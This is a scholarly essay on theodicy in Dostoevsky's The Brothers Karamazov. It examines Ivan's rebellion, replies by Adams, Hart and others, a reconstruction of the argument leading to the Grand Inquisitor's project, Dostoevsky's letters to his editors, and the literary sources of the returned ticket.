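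Adams objects that standard defences show at most that God is good at making worlds. A world could be excellent overall even if some people's lives in it were ruined, and God would not have been good to those people. She imagines a truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child. Learning that God accepted the death to achieve the best available balance of good over evil would hardly console him, and it would give him more reason to think that God did not care about him. Adams also thinks that a reasonable person who didn't know who he would be in a world would refuse to enter it if horrors there might permanently ruin his life.

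Adams borrows a distinction between balancing off an evil and defeating it from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A pleasant evening can balance off a bad morning without making the morning any better. An ugly patch of colour is defeated when it has a place in a beautiful painting. Adams thinks that closeness to God after death is so much greater than any earthly good or evil that it would more than balance off even the girl's night in the privy. She expects God to defeat that night as well, by making it part of the girl's relationship with him. The girl might find that her pain lets her know what Christ suffered, or God might thank her for what she went through, as the medieval mystic Julian of Norwich imagined. Adams also suggests that suffering may itself be an obscure glimpse of God's inner life.

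Adams does not claim to know why God allowed such suffering. She compares the victim to a two-year-old who cannot understand why her mother permits her heart surgery, but knows from her mother's care that she is loved. The comparison does not fit the girl in the privy well, because her mother was asleep rather than beside her, and when she prayed to God, nobody came. Adams would answer that the girl will one day discover that God was there all along.

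Even so, Adams meets more of Ivan's objections than Plantinga or Hick does. She does not justify the girl's suffering by anyone else's good. Ivan asks what becomes of the harmony if there is a hell, and Adams rejects eternal hell. In a later book, quoted in the blog post *Christ and Horrors Part 3 Horror Defeat* (2007), she says that God has to defeat horrors for everyone. She also insists that an injustice God defeats was still an injustice. Ivan stays out of the harmony because he thinks everyone inside has to approve of the suffering it required. If Adams is right, the girl could be happy there and still say that what her parents did to her was vile. It is less clear that she could also still say that God should have stopped them.

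Ivan would probably object most to Adams's claim that, in the end, no victim will wish the suffering away. These victims would sound to him like Richard on the way to the guillotine. Adams lets the victims judge their own lives, which is better than judging for them, but by then God has made them blissful. *On Letting Go of Theodicy* also argues against her on this subject. Tracy objects that even if God makes every life good in the end, he should not make people suffer more than necessary along the way. So someone still has to explain why God permits such terrible evils at all.

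### Refusing to justify anything

Some believers are anti-theodicists, who trust God but refuse to justify the suffering he permits. Trakakis says they often argue on moral grounds. Anyone who believed that every act of torture served some purpose of God's would have to see the victim as a means to it, and would find it harder to make sense of his own pity for her. The Catholic philosopher Brian Davies argues instead from the nature of God. He denies that God is a person with properties like ours, and on this view God has no duties he could fail to carry out. This removes Ivan's complaint, but it is hard to recognise such a God as the "dear, kind God" of the girl's prayer.

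The Orthodox theologian David Bentley Hart also rejects justifications for suffering while still believing in God. In *The Doors of the Sea* (2005), written after the Indian Ocean tsunami, he treats Ivan's protest as closer to the Gospel than the theodicies Ivan attacks. He argues that in the New Testament death and cruelty are enemies Christ came to overthrow, and that God never needed them for a plan. He expects God to raise the girl from the dead and comfort her, rather than show her why her tears were necessary, because he believes they were not.

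Hart shows that a person can share Ivan's disgust at theodicy and still hope for heaven. But he also has to explain why God did not overthrow these enemies sooner. He answers that God wanted creatures who would love him freely and so left them able to turn away. In his view the girl's tears have no purpose, but God still had a reason for permitting them, much the same reason Plantinga gives.

Trakakis thinks that religious anti-theodicists do not go far enough. They deny that God has reasons for letting children suffer, but like the theodicists they criticise, they still trust that he has a plan for the world and will win in the end. Ivan grants that God will win but refuses to take part. Trakakis concludes that theodicy after Auschwitz is obscene, and would be even if it were true. On this view, Ivan's refusal does not depend on whether God exists.

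He also suggests that Ivan both accepts and rejects God, and that readers should not try to explain this contradiction away. He bases this reading on the French writer Albert Camus, whose rebel says yes and no at once. But Ivan's position need not be contradictory. A conscript can believe that his government is legitimate and that it will win the war, and still refuse to fight. Ivan's refusal is coherent in the same way, but it does no more than a theodicy would for the girl, who was praying for someone to protect her.

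### Alyosha's and Zosima's answers

Alyosha does not try to justify the girl's suffering either. When Ivan asks who could have the right to forgive her parents, Alyosha names Christ, who gave his innocent blood for everyone. He does not explain why Christ's own suffering should give him the right to forgive what was done to someone else. Adams mentions one possible explanation. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus says that whatever people do to the least of his brothers they do to him, and Mother Teresa seems to have taken this to mean that the sufferings of the poorest are Christ's own. If so, the parents locked Christ in the privy along with the girl, and he can forgive them as one of their victims, but not on her behalf.

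Alyosha has just said that he would not build a happy world on the blood of one innocent victim, yet he now tells Ivan that the harmony rests on Christ's. He presumably thinks Christ's case is different because Christ gave his blood willingly. That difference matters, since a God who shares the suffering is unlike an architect who leaves it all to others. But the girl did not choose to suffer, and the harmony depends on her suffering too.

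Dostoevsky gives his fuller answer to Ivan through the elder Zosima. In Book VI, Zosima recalls his brother Markel, who told his family before dying young that each person is responsible for everyone and everything. Zosima understood this only later, as a young officer, on the morning of a duel. He knelt and begged pardon of his servant, whom he had struck in the face the evening before. At the duel, he let his opponent fire and then threw his own pistol away.

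Zosima's point is a practical one, that people affect one another in ways they never find out about. He warns that a man who walks past a child with an angry face may plant something evil in the child without noticing him. This doesn't make everyone equally to blame for every crime. If Markel meant that, he was wrong, since a stranger in another town did not lock the girl up. But it does mean that nobody can stand apart from the world's evil and merely judge it. Ivan says his Euclidean understanding shows him suffering for which "there are none guilty", and Zosima in effect answers that everyone is guilty.

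Zosima calls acting on this responsibility active love. In Book II, he talks to Madame Hohlakov, a wealthy widow who cannot bring herself to believe in life after death. He tells her that nobody can prove it, but that she can become convinced of it by loving the people around her actively and tirelessly. He warns her that this is harsh work compared with love in dreams. He once knew a doctor who found that the more he loved humanity in general, the less he could stand individual people. Ivan confesses to much the same failing before he tells his stories about the children.

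In his First Things essay, the literary scholar Ralph Wood calls Ivan's case "intellectually unanswerable" and concludes that Dostoevsky answers it with deeds, without attempting a logical answer anywhere in the book. Ivan clips newspaper stories about suffering children, while Alyosha seeks out the unhappy children of his own town and befriends Ilyusha, the sick son of a poor captain, and the other schoolboys. Wood is right about how the novel works, but "unanswerable" is too strong. Ivan's case rests on the moral premise that anyone who enters the harmony approves of the suffering it requires, and Adams gives believers some reason to doubt that premise.

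Ivan could fairly complain that he asked how anyone could accept a harmony that depends on children's suffering, and Zosima tells him how to live instead. A neighbour with active love would have broken down the privy door to free the girl. But an atheist could have done so too, and neither of them would know why God had not. Ivan could do everything Zosima asks and still reject the harmony.

Zosima can answer one of Ivan's claims. Ivan thinks that Christlike love is impossible on earth, and if Alyosha's friendships prove him wrong, then he has condemned the world without knowing some of the best things in it. The world would then be better than he supposed, but that would not excuse what was done to the girl in the privy.

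Dostoevsky also limits what active love can do. Ilyusha dies despite Alyosha's care. In Book VI, Zosima marvels at Job, to whom God gave new children after the first had died, and says that old grief gradually turns into quiet joy. The dying Ilyusha tells his father to find another good boy and love him instead, but his father says he does not want another boy.

Wood argues that Dostoevsky ties the problem of evil to the question of human freedom, so that a person's answer to one determines his answer to the other. God's defenders usually connect them too. Plantinga names freedom as the good for which God might permit suffering, and Hart still relies on it even though he rejects the other justifications. Someone who believes them but agrees with Ivan that the suffering is too great may begin to wonder whether people should have that freedom at all.

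## How does Ivan's refusal become a plan to remove freedom?

In "Rebellion", Ivan never suggests taking anyone's freedom away. He mentions freedom once in the Standard Ebooks text, when he remarks that people wanted it although they knew it would make them unhappy. A few minutes later he tells Alyosha about the Grand Inquisitor, a ruler who boasts of having defeated freedom for good. Malešević (2021), in *The Grand Inquisitor: The Paths of Freedom*, treats this story as the culmination of the whole rebellion. On this reading, Ivan concludes that evil shows that God made a mistake in creating the world, and that freedom is the basis of that evil. But Ivan does not say in "Rebellion" that God was wrong to make people free. To get from his refusal to the Inquisitor's project, a reader has to add premises, and most of them come from the Inquisitor.

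### What the two speeches share

Ivan says people "stole fire from heaven" and became unhappy. In the Standard Ebooks text of the story, the Inquisitor predicts that people will follow whoever promises them fire from heaven, and will come back to the Church hungry when they do not get it. He also asks "how can rebels be happy?" Ivan has just told Alyosha that one can hardly live in rebellion and that he wants to live. The Inquisitor thinks nearly everyone is in this position, rebellious by nature but too weak to keep rebelling. According to an essay on the story in *Partisan Review* (1954), freedom here means carrying the rebellion through to the end, and happiness means giving it up completely. People who do neither are left without freedom or happiness.

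Ivan and the Inquisitor disagree about whether adults are to blame. Ivan says there is no need to pity them, because they chose freedom knowingly. The Inquisitor asks how the weak can be at fault for failing to bear what only the strong could bear. He can pity them because he thinks of them as children. He compares them to schoolchildren who have driven out their teacher, and says they will be happy once someone takes charge of them again. Ivan had limited his argument to children, and the Inquisitor extends it to almost everybody by treating adults as children too.

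The Inquisitor also acts on Ivan's remark that the whole world of knowledge is not worth the girl's prayer. In his plan, only the hundred thousand rulers will know good and evil, and they will bear this knowledge as a curse. When Christ returns to judge the world, the Inquisitor means to point to a thousand million "happy children who have known no sin". They will have sinned, but with his permission, and they will have left the worrying to him.

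The Inquisitor also echoes Ivan, to a smaller degree, on what human beings are capable of. Ivan says that Christ could love people as he did because he was God, "but we are not gods". The Inquisitor says that Christ refused the temptation on the temple roof proudly and well, like God, and asks whether the weak race of men are gods too. Ivan leaves open whether people fail to love because of their bad qualities or because of their nature, while the Inquisitor has no doubt that the fault is in their nature.

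English readers miss some of these links. In *Братья Карамазовы* (2017), a Russian text of the novel, Ivan asks why children should become material for somebody else's harmony, and the Inquisitor asks Christ whether the weak must serve as material for the great and the strong. Constance Garnett leaves out "material" in the second passage, while the Pevear and Volokhonsky translation in Dostoevsky's *Grand Inquisitor* (2016) keeps it. The Inquisitor is making Ivan's complaint against God, but on behalf of the weak instead of children. In the Russian, Ivan also says that a beast hides in every man, including a beast let off its chain. Garnett calls it a demon, which hides the resemblance to the beast that the Inquisitor expects to crawl up and lick the rulers' feet. The Inquisitor's beast comes from the Book of Revelation, so Dostoevsky may not have intended the echo, but it fits because the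 Inquisitor claims he can tame what Ivan found in the torturers.

Ivan and the Inquisitor are both impatient with a heaven that comes later, but Ivan wants justice on earth, where he can see it, while the Inquisitor offers happiness on earth. Ivan's word is *vozmezdie*, which means retribution, and a contented population in some future century would repay nothing to the boy whom the hounds killed. To address past wrongs, the Inquisitor will tell his subjects that any sin they commit with permission will be expiated. He uses the same Russian verb that Ivan used when he asked how anyone could expiate the girl's tears. Ivan had no answer to that question, while the Inquisitor has a reassuring story that he does not believe himself.

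Both men say they act from love of humanity. When Alyosha objects that no such Inquisitor could exist, Ivan asks him to imagine a man who lived on roots in the desert, trying to make himself free and perfect. The man then saw that his own perfection was no great blessing if God had made millions of other people incapable of it, and he turned back. The Inquisitor tells Christ that he too had hoped to stand among the elect, but left the proud for the sake of the humble. Like Ivan, he gave back his ticket because of what happened to other people, but he went further than Ivan and joined an organisation.

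### A reconstruction of the missing argument

Neither Ivan nor the Inquisitor sets out the following argument. It is a reconstruction of how someone could start from the rebellion and end with the Inquisitor's project:

1. No good justifies the torture of innocents.
2. Such suffering comes from human freedom.
3. So freedom costs too much.
4. No God will put this right.
5. Most people cannot use freedom well.
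6. Whoever can lift the burden should.
7. So freedom should be taken away.

Ivan argues for premise 1 throughout "Rebellion", and Alyosha accepts at least part of it when he declines to be the architect. Premise 2 barely appears. Ivan takes all his examples from human cruelty and, as Ralph Wood points out in First Things, leaves out floods, earthquakes and disease. But right after his remark about freedom, Ivan says that with his Euclidean mind he can know only that there is suffering, that nobody is guilty, and that one thing follows from another. If that were true, the general's cruelty would result from earlier causes, and it would be odd to blame freedom for it. Ivan calls this view nonsense and says he cannot live by it, but he does not refute it.

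The Inquisitor is surer of premise 2 and extends it to hunger. He says free people will never learn to share, so there will never be enough bread for everyone while they stay free. He admits that his Church makes no bread and only takes people's own loaves and hands them back, but he expects them to be more grateful for receiving the bread from his hands than for the bread itself. His prediction that people cannot distribute food fairly without a master is hard to believe, because many free countries have since fed themselves.

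The phrase "costs too much" in step 3 could mean that God should not have given people freedom, or that people who already have it should lose it. Premises 1 and 2 support at most the first reading. Someone can think that nobody should have built a town on a flood plain without thinking that soldiers should now clear the inhabitants out. Ivan does not explicitly say even that God should not have given people freedom. He weighs the children's tears against knowledge, truth and the harmony. Wood writes that in Ivan's view the exercise of free will in Eden is not worth the tears of one little girl. Wood reasonably infers this from what Ivan says.

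Premise 4 is harder to find in "Rebellion", where Ivan grants that God will bring about the harmony but thinks it will not make up for what the children suffered. This means that nobody can put the matter right, including any human ruler, so Ivan's claim gives no one a reason to take over from God. The Inquisitor needs a different claim, that God will not act and has left the work to somebody else. He can make this claim because the Inquisitor does not believe in God, as Ivan concedes to Alyosha. The argument moves easily from one claim to the other because "God will not put this right" could express either.

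The Inquisitor supports premise 5 mainly with history and prophecy. He tells Christ to look at what people are like after fifteen centuries. He predicts that freedom and science will confuse them so badly that some will destroy themselves, others will destroy one another, and the rest will crawl back and beg the Church to save them from themselves. This prophecy is not evidence until it comes true. The people of Seville do obey him, even when he arrests a man they have just been worshipping, but they may be acting from fear rather than natural weakness, since he had burned almost a hundred people in front of them the day before.

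Premise 6 turns a protester into a ruler. González Vallejos thinks that Ivan's rebellion does not try to put man in God's place, but that the Inquisitor does so when he accepts the kingdoms Christ refused. He also thinks the Inquisitor is making a childish excuse when he says freedom is too heavy a burden for ordinary people. That is too dismissive, because most people believe something like premise 6 about everyday help. If you see someone struggling under a load and can take it from him, you probably should. But premise 6 sets no limit on what the helper may do, and it does not require him to ask first.

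In his preface to the poem, Ivan describes an old monastery tale, *The Wanderings of Our Lady Through Hell*, in which pity for the suffering leads to a plea for mercy rather than a plan to remove freedom. Mary sees sinners in a burning lake and begs God to have mercy on all of them. God points to the nail wounds in her son's hands and feet and asks how he can forgive the men who tortured him, which is close to what Ivan has just asked about the general. Mary calls on all the saints and angels to kneel and plead with her, and she wins the sinners a rest from their torments every year between Good Friday and Trinity Day, without asking them to give up anything in return. They thank God by calling him just, which Ivan did not want to do at the end of history. Ivan admires the tale and says his own poem would have been of the same kind if he had lived when the tale was written.

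The Inquisitor could also reach his conclusion without Ivan's argument in "Rebellion". In the University of Notre Dame's *Fyodor Dostoevsky’s The Grand Inquisitor*, a teaching essay, Jessica Reeg reconstructs his reasoning without using that chapter. In her version, people must freely choose to resist temptation to be saved, and since most are too weak, hundreds of millions will suffer eternal damnation. The Church cannot save them by removing their freedom, but it can at least make them secure and happy on earth. The premise about damnation does not fit the text, because the Inquisitor says his subjects will find only death beyond the grave. Her argument does not need it either, since the weak go to hell whether or not the Church rules them. Without that premise, her version is close to the Inquisitor's own argument, and it does not mention tortured children. "Rebellion" adds the idea that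 some suffering is so bad that no benefit can excuse it. A reader who has accepted that idea will be more ready to think that freedom must be removed, whatever good it does.

### The free-will defence turned round

The Inquisitor agrees with the free-will defence that people cause much suffering by misusing their freedom, but he does not think freedom is worth that suffering. He says the freedom Christ suffered for has brought people only unrest, confusion and unhappiness. He and a defender such as Plantinga could agree about every cruelty in history and who chose to commit it, and still disagree about whether God should have allowed the choice.

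The Inquisitor puts a low value on freedom because so few people benefit from it. He cites the vision in Revelation of twelve thousand people from each of the tribes of Israel who will rise first from the dead. He says they endured years of hunger in the desert and were more like gods than men, yet there were only some thousands of them. In his view, everyone else received the same freedom and has failed with it. Defenders of freedom usually reply that a free person can do a kind of good that an unfree person cannot. The Inquisitor can accept this and still say that hardly anyone does such good, and that the millions who fail suffer for the sake of the few who succeed.

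Plantinga's argument may even strengthen the case for removing freedom. If not even God can guarantee what free people will do, no government can either. Someone who has already decided that the evil free people do is intolerable will then see freedom as the only thing left to remove.

But the Inquisitor cannot remove freedom in Plantinga's sense, which depends only on whether earlier causes settle a person's choice. He can feed people, frighten them and answer all their moral questions, and they may still be free to hurt a child. To prevent that, he would have to control what they do, because people who give up their freedom of conscience and let him decide what is right can still do wrong.

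### The general and his hounds

Step 7 is the weakest in the argument, as Ivan's story about the general shows. The general could decide for himself what was good and evil, but so could people in the province who did not hunt children. He also had two thousand serfs, hundreds of hounds, nearly a hundred mounted dog-boys and the conviction that he had earned absolute power over his people's lives. To save the boy, someone had to take away the general's power over him, but could have left the general free to judge right and wrong for himself.

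Ivan mentions two limits of this kind. He sets the story in the darkest days of serfdom and adds "long live the Liberator of the People", meaning Tsar Alexander II, who abolished serfdom in 1861. He also believes that the authorities later took away the general's control of his estates. That came too late to save the boy, but neither measure required anyone to stop judging good and evil. Abolition gave millions of people more freedom by ending their owners' power over them. The general, a landowner, could commit his crime because the boy and his mother were almost powerless, so it would be at least as natural to conclude from it that too few people were free. Alyosha says something similar when, in Pevear and Volokhonsky's translation, he tells Ivan that the Inquisitors simply want a future serfdom "with them as the landowners".

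The general also needed other people to obey him. His men took the boy from his mother, and in the morning the dog-boys shouted at him to run. Some of them may have been too frightened to refuse, and others may have given up asking whether the general's orders were right. If the Inquisitor took over everyone's conscience, more people would give up asking. He already counts on such people in Seville to help him burn Christ. Freedom of conscience was one of the few things that might have protected the boy, if a huntsman had used it.

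Another case in "Rebellion" supports the Inquisitor's argument better. An educated man flogged his seven-year-old daughter with a birch rod, pleased that its twigs would make it sting more. In court, his lawyer called it an everyday family matter, the jury acquitted him, and the public roared with delight. Here the law did limit what a father could do, but enforcing it depended on jurors who used their freedom badly. The Inquisitor could argue that limits on power will always fail this way, because somebody has to enforce them.

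This is a real difficulty, but the Inquisitor's plan does not solve it. He would move all the judging from ordinary jurors to a hundred thousand rulers whom nobody could overrule. He says these rulers are strong, clever and unhappy, but gives no reason to think they would have been harder on the father. If the jurors were wrong, a journalist could at least say so, and Ivan, who reads about such cases, could be angry about it. In the Inquisitor's state, the public would gladly accept the verdict, relieved not to have to think about it.

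### Is choosing itself the torment?

The Inquisitor might reply that he was never trying to stop people like the general. He never mentions a tortured child in his speech. He says that nothing makes people suffer more than freedom of conscience. In his account, Christ took away the firm ancient law and left each person to decide what is good and evil with only Christ's image as a guide, which most people find agonizing. Limiting what landowners and fathers can do would not relieve that suffering.

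The Inquisitor says that a man who has plenty of bread but does not know what to live for would rather destroy himself than go on living. So people look for something to worship, and it has to be beyond dispute, because they cannot be at peace with a belief while their neighbours reject it. They therefore tell one another to abandon their gods, and they kill those who refuse. If this is right, freedom of conscience does lead to the slaughter of innocents, since children die in religious wars too. This is the best connection between the Inquisitor's complaint and Ivan's. But on the Inquisitor's own account, people kill because they crave a common worship, and it is possible to judge for oneself without forcing others to agree. He would answer that hardly anyone can bear to do so. His evidence is the wars, which show that many people could not, but we can learn little from them about those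 who lived peacefully beside neighbours of another faith.

Apart from the wars, the reply shifts from the torture of children to the distress of making choices. Premise 1 is convincing because it is about that torture. An adult who lies awake over a difficult decision is unhappy, but most people would not say that nothing could justify that distress. Ivan has also left adults out of his argument, and the small children he speaks for do not have this trouble. The Inquisitor would have to weigh the distress of choosing against whatever people gain by it, because Ivan reserves his absolute refusal for torture.

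He would also have to explain why the pain many people feel at this freedom justifies taking it from everyone. Someone who wants guidance can look for a guide, as Alyosha did when he became a novice under Zosima. Wood contrasts the Inquisitor's coercive authority with the kind that invites people to submit freely for the sake of some good. Zosima does not try to keep Alyosha, who has just told Ivan that the elder is sending him out of the monastery into the world.

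Wood goes further and argues that the Inquisitor has misunderstood freedom. The Inquisitor imagines a solitary person who invents his own good and evil, which would naturally be unbearable. In the Orthodox tradition, Wood says, people become free through their ties to God and to one another. He cites the theologian Vladimir Lossky, who thought that having to choose at all is a sign of fallen human nature, because people no longer see their true good clearly. On this view, the Inquisitor's subjects need company and help, which they can receive without losing their freedom.

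The Inquisitor could agree with much of this. He too thinks that having to choose makes people miserable, and he plans to persuade them that they will be free only when they renounce their freedom to him. The difference must be in how people come to submit and what they submit to. Alyosha knows who Zosima is and what he believes, whereas the Inquisitor will deceive his subjects into thinking that they are obeying Christ.

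### "We have corrected Thy work"

The Inquisitor says his Church has corrected Christ's work. "Work" is Garnett's word. Pevear and Volokhonsky have "deed", and the older translation that the University of Notre Dame uses has "corrected and improved Thy teaching". The word in *Братья Карамазовы* is *podvig*, a heroic or self-denying deed, which the Inquisitor has already used for Christ's refusal to throw himself from the temple. He is therefore correcting Christ's specific decision not to win people over with a display of power.

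Ivan's complaint was much wider, covering the whole of God's world. If the Inquisitor is an unbeliever, he cannot consistently make that complaint, because he does not think anyone created the world. He can object only that Christ taught people to live in a way they were too weak for. Yet he often talks as though God had made them badly. He says people were created rebels, and Ivan, summing up the old man's view, calls them "incomplete, empirical creatures created in jest". The Russian word translated as "empirical" is closer to "trial", as in a trial version the maker never finished. The Inquisitor seems to have stopped believing in a creator but kept Ivan's anger at him.

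The Inquisitor arrests Christ just after seeing him raise a dead girl on the cathedral steps. His face darkens when the child sits up in her coffin. Her mother had said, "If it is Thou, raise my child!" This sounds a little like the devil's challenge to Christ to prove who he was, but she wanted her daughter back, and he raised the girl out of compassion.

Ivan does not say what the girl died of. If it was an illness, human freedom did not cause her death, and the Inquisitor could not have prevented it by taking freedom away. Christ brings her back without taking control of anyone's conscience, unless the miracle forces people to believe. The Inquisitor later says that any new revelation would interfere with the freedom of people's faith, but the crowd had recognised Christ and begun to follow him before he performed a miracle.

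The Inquisitor says he arrested Christ because Christ has come to hinder the Church. He might add that the one child Christ has just raised from the dead matters very little against the peace of millions, and that people who have seen Christ may start wanting their freedom back. That is a good reason if he wants a settled population, but if he mainly wanted children to stop suffering, he would have asked Christ to stay.

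## Did Dostoevsky mean the one to lead to the other?

Dostoevsky thought that people who protest as Ivan does tend to arrive at the Inquisitor's position, and he told his editor so while the two chapters were going to press. But his letters describe Ivan as openly agreeing with the Inquisitor, which he never quite does in the novel. Dostoevsky had also known the critic Vissarion Belinsky, whose views changed in a similar way. In March 1841 Belinsky refused a future harmony in terms very close to Ivan's, and by September he was writing that people must be forced to be happy.

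### The letters to Lyubimov

*The Russian Messenger* published "Rebellion" and "The Grand Inquisitor" in its May and June 1879 issues, so the first readers had about a month to think about Ivan returning his ticket before they read about the Inquisitor. Dostoevsky wrote about each instalment to Nikolay Lyubimov, the journal's associate editor.

In the letter of 10 May, Dostoevsky called Book V the culminating point of the novel. He wrote that Ivan's convictions sum up the Russian anarchism of the day, and that Ivan denies the meaning of God's creation rather than God. Ivan takes a theme Dostoevsky considered unassailable, the senselessness of children's suffering, and from it "deduces the absurdity of the whole of historical actuality". Dostoevsky added that socialism began with the same denial that history has a meaning and ended with a programme of destruction. He promised that Zosima's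 last words would triumphantly refute Ivan in the June number.

He also told Lyubimov where he had found the stories about children. The case of the girl in the privy had recently come to trial. He begged Lyubimov not to cut the word "excrement", because all the newspapers had used it two months earlier, and he cited an article in the newspaper *Golos* titled "The Mecklenburgh Mother". He believed the story of the general had appeared in *The Archiv* the previous winter and that many papers had then reprinted it. Trakakis traces it to *The Russian Messenger* itself, so Dostoevsky may have misremembered. He had reason to insist on facts, because critics had complained that the revolutionaries in his earlier novel *The Devils* were unrealistic. His friend Konstantin Pobedonostsev, a conservative statesman, had since told him of arrested anarchists who were astonishingly like them. Dostoevsky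 wanted Lyubimov to see that Ivan, too, was based on a real kind of person.

Dostoevsky himself connected the two chapters in his letter of 11 June about "The Grand Inquisitor". He wrote that the most vehement of modern deniers supports the devil's advice and calls it a surer way to human happiness than Christ's. Such a man arrives at bread, the Tower of Babel (by which Dostoevsky meant the future kingdom of socialism) and "the completest overthrow of freedom of conscience". Dostoevsky thought that most Russian socialists lied about this ideal, but that Ivan was a sincere one who "frankly confesses" that he agrees with the Inquisitor's view of mankind and thinks Christianity has placed people higher than they really stand.

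In Dostoevsky's May letter the denial leads to anarchism, and in his June letter it leads to a society whose rulers treat people like cattle. Anarchists want no rulers, but Dostoevsky thought they would end up with absolute ones, much as the Inquisitor expects free people to crawl back to the Church. In *The Devils*, the theorist Shigalyov starts from unlimited freedom and, to his dismay, arrives at unlimited despotism.

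Dostoevsky did not explain in either letter why a man horrified by the torture of children should want to overthrow freedom of conscience. He wrote only that such people come to want this, which could be true even if they have no good reason to. Similarly, someone may notice that many gamblers become thieves without thinking that gambling commits a person to stealing. The letters are therefore good evidence that Dostoevsky meant readers to see a connection, but much weaker evidence that Ivan's refusal supports the Inquisitor's project.

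### Does Ivan agree with the Inquisitor?

In the conversation, Ivan never frankly makes the confession that Dostoevsky described to Lyubimov. When Alyosha asks whether he is with the Inquisitor, Ivan laughs the poem off and asks whether Alyosha really supposes he is going straight off to join the men correcting Christ's work. "Good Lord, it's no business of mine," he says. He wants only to live to thirty and then dash the cup to the ground.

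Ivan does not say here that the Inquisitor is wrong. A man can think his country needs a dictator without wanting to be one or work for one. A few minutes earlier, Ivan had defended the old man warmly. He said that the "poor blind creatures" should at least think themselves happy on the way to death, and that the great idealist had not dreamt his dream of harmony for such geese. He was describing what the Inquisitor came to believe, but he sounded as if he believed it too. He then noticed how hard he was defending "my idea" and dropped the subject.

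Dostoevsky's description is therefore about half right. Ivan probably shares the Inquisitor's low opinion of ordinary people. But he shows no sign of believing that anyone who sees their weakness has a duty to take charge of them, and without that belief the rebellion doesn't lead to the Inquisitor's project. The Inquisitor gave up his place among the elect to look after the weak, while Ivan, who is twenty-three, plans to go on enjoying life and its sticky spring leaves until he is thirty.

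Alyosha does not believe Ivan. He says Ivan is going away to join the Inquisitor's party, and that otherwise he will kill himself, because nobody could endure such ideas. Ivan answers that the Karamazovs' baseness gives them the strength to endure anything. He may sink into debauchery, or escape it until he is thirty and then manage "in the Karamazov way", by treating everything as lawful. This would be a selfish way to live with his rebellion, and he does not claim that it would make anyone else happy.

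Later, in Book XI, when Ivan is ill and close to madness, he talks with a devil who is probably a hallucination. When the devil mentions his poem "The Grand Inquisitor", Ivan goes crimson with shame and forbids him to speak of it. The devil then reminds him of another of his compositions, "The Geological Cataclysm", in which humanity gives up God, people learn to love one another without hoping for a reward in heaven, and nobody rules over anyone's conscience. But according to the devil, Ivan reckoned that human stupidity would delay this future for at least a thousand years, and that anyone who already understood could meanwhile live as he pleased. Both this free future without God and the one under the Inquisitor reflect Ivan's low opinion of most people as they are now.

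### Writing to a conservative editor

Dostoevsky had reasons to make Ivan sound guiltier than he is. He was asking *The Russian Messenger*, a conservative journal, to print what he called extreme blasphemy. On 19 May, while waiting for the proofs, he told Pobedonostsev he had a feeling that the journal might suddenly decide not to publish. He had already changed "a Tsar's crown" to "a glorious crown" in a song that the servant Smerdyakov sings, in case that was necessary, though he asked Lyubimov to restore the original wording if he could. A writer in this position would naturally stress that Ivan was heading for disaster and that a refutation was coming.

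Dostoevsky gave Pobedonostsev much the same account of Ivan's denial, writing that socialists no longer bother to disprove God's existence and instead deny God's world and its meaning. This supports the letters to Lyubimov, but it would be better evidence if he had written it to a radical friend, because Pobedonostsev was hardly a neutral audience. According to *Pobedonostsev His Life and Thought*, the two men were close acquaintances from late 1871, and Pobedonostsev later became the "grey eminence" of Tsar Alexander III. Leonid Grossman, in *Dostoevsky and Government Circles of the 1870s*, holds that in his last years Dostoevsky sharpened the ideology of his fiction to agree with the general direction of those circles.

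Dostoevsky had promised Lyubimov a triumph, but he was less sure of himself with Pobedonostsev. He wrote to him in May that he had described the denial "just as I felt it myself". In August, when Pobedonostsev pointed out that Ivan's propositions still had no reply, Dostoevsky answered that this was his whole trouble. He meant Zosima's book as the reply, but it was an indirect one, an "artistic picture" of the opposite outlook, and he did not know whether it would be enough.

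Dostoevsky probably didn't invent the connection between denial and tyranny to please an editor. He had been attacking socialism in print for years, and he thought *The Devils* had permanently compromised him with liberal critics. But his letters can't settle what Ivan believes, because they describe Ivan as frank in a scene where he is evasive.

In December 1879, Dostoevsky again mentioned the two ideas together, this time in a letter to Mikhail Katkov, the journal's editor. Andrey Sharavin, Irina Startseva and Yaroslav Rezakov quote it in *The Motif of Returning the Ticket to God*. He wrote that conceptions such as the returned ticket and the Grand Inquisitor smell of epilepsy and tormented nights, but that such people exist and a writer has to describe them. He treated both as products of the same kind of mind, but did not say that one follows from the other.

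Dostoevsky must also have thought Ivan was right to refuse happiness built on suffering. On 8 June 1880, he gave a speech in Moscow honouring the poet Alexander Pushkin. *The Great Pushkin Celebration of 1880*, by Kimball, heads one part of the speech "Can one buy happiness with the suffering of others?" In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Tatyana loves Onegin but will not leave her husband for him, and Dostoevsky praised her for refusing to build her happiness on another person's misery. He then put Ivan's architect question to the audience in his own voice, replacing the child with a dishonoured old man. He evidently expected them to refuse, as Alyosha does. So he shared Ivan's objection but rejected the conclusion that the whole of creation has no meaning.

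### Where the ticket came from

Dostoevsky borrowed the image of the ticket and much of Ivan's refusal. The writers he may have borrowed from drew very different political conclusions.

Many scholars trace Ivan's ticket to Schiller's early poem "Resignation". Its speaker stands on the dark bridge of eternity and hands back his warrant for happiness unopened, because he has never known any. He gave up pleasure for truth and has come to claim his reward. He learns that people may choose either hope or pleasure, that hoping was his reward, and that he cannot recover in eternity what he let pass.

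Ivan makes the same gesture for a different reason. Schiller's speaker grieves for himself and complains that he has not been rewarded, while Ivan grieves for the children and refuses any compensation. *Schiller and The Brothers Karamazov* adds that the speaker still believes God will make up for suffering. The end of the poem is closer to Ivan's view that no later happiness can undo what happened to the boy.

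Schiller did not write about a ticket either. To support the connection, the scholar Dmitry Chizhevsky cited a Russian translation in which the speaker returns a charter of entry to an earthly paradise, which sounds much like Ivan. But Sharavin and colleagues point out that this translation was not published until 1886, five years after Dostoevsky died. Dostoevsky owned a collection of Schiller's poems with two other translations, in which the speaker returns a receipt or a sealed pledge. He also read German and had Schiller in the original.

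V. S. Parsamov has proposed another source, the *St Petersburg Dialogues* (1821) of Joseph de Maistre, a Catholic conservative from Savoy. One of the speakers, a Count, says that if he were alone in the world and fate had hurt nobody but him, he would watch everything that happens as a magnificent spectacle, but he adds that his entrance ticket has cost him dear. In a draft of the novel, Ivan gives back his entrance ticket because it costs too much. This is closer to de Maistre's wording than the published text is. The *Dialogues* had no Russian translation until 1998, but Dostoevsky knew French very well. Parsamov's proposal is plausible but not certain, since "ticket" was an ordinary word that Dostoevsky used 139 times, for things such as trains, concerts and trials.

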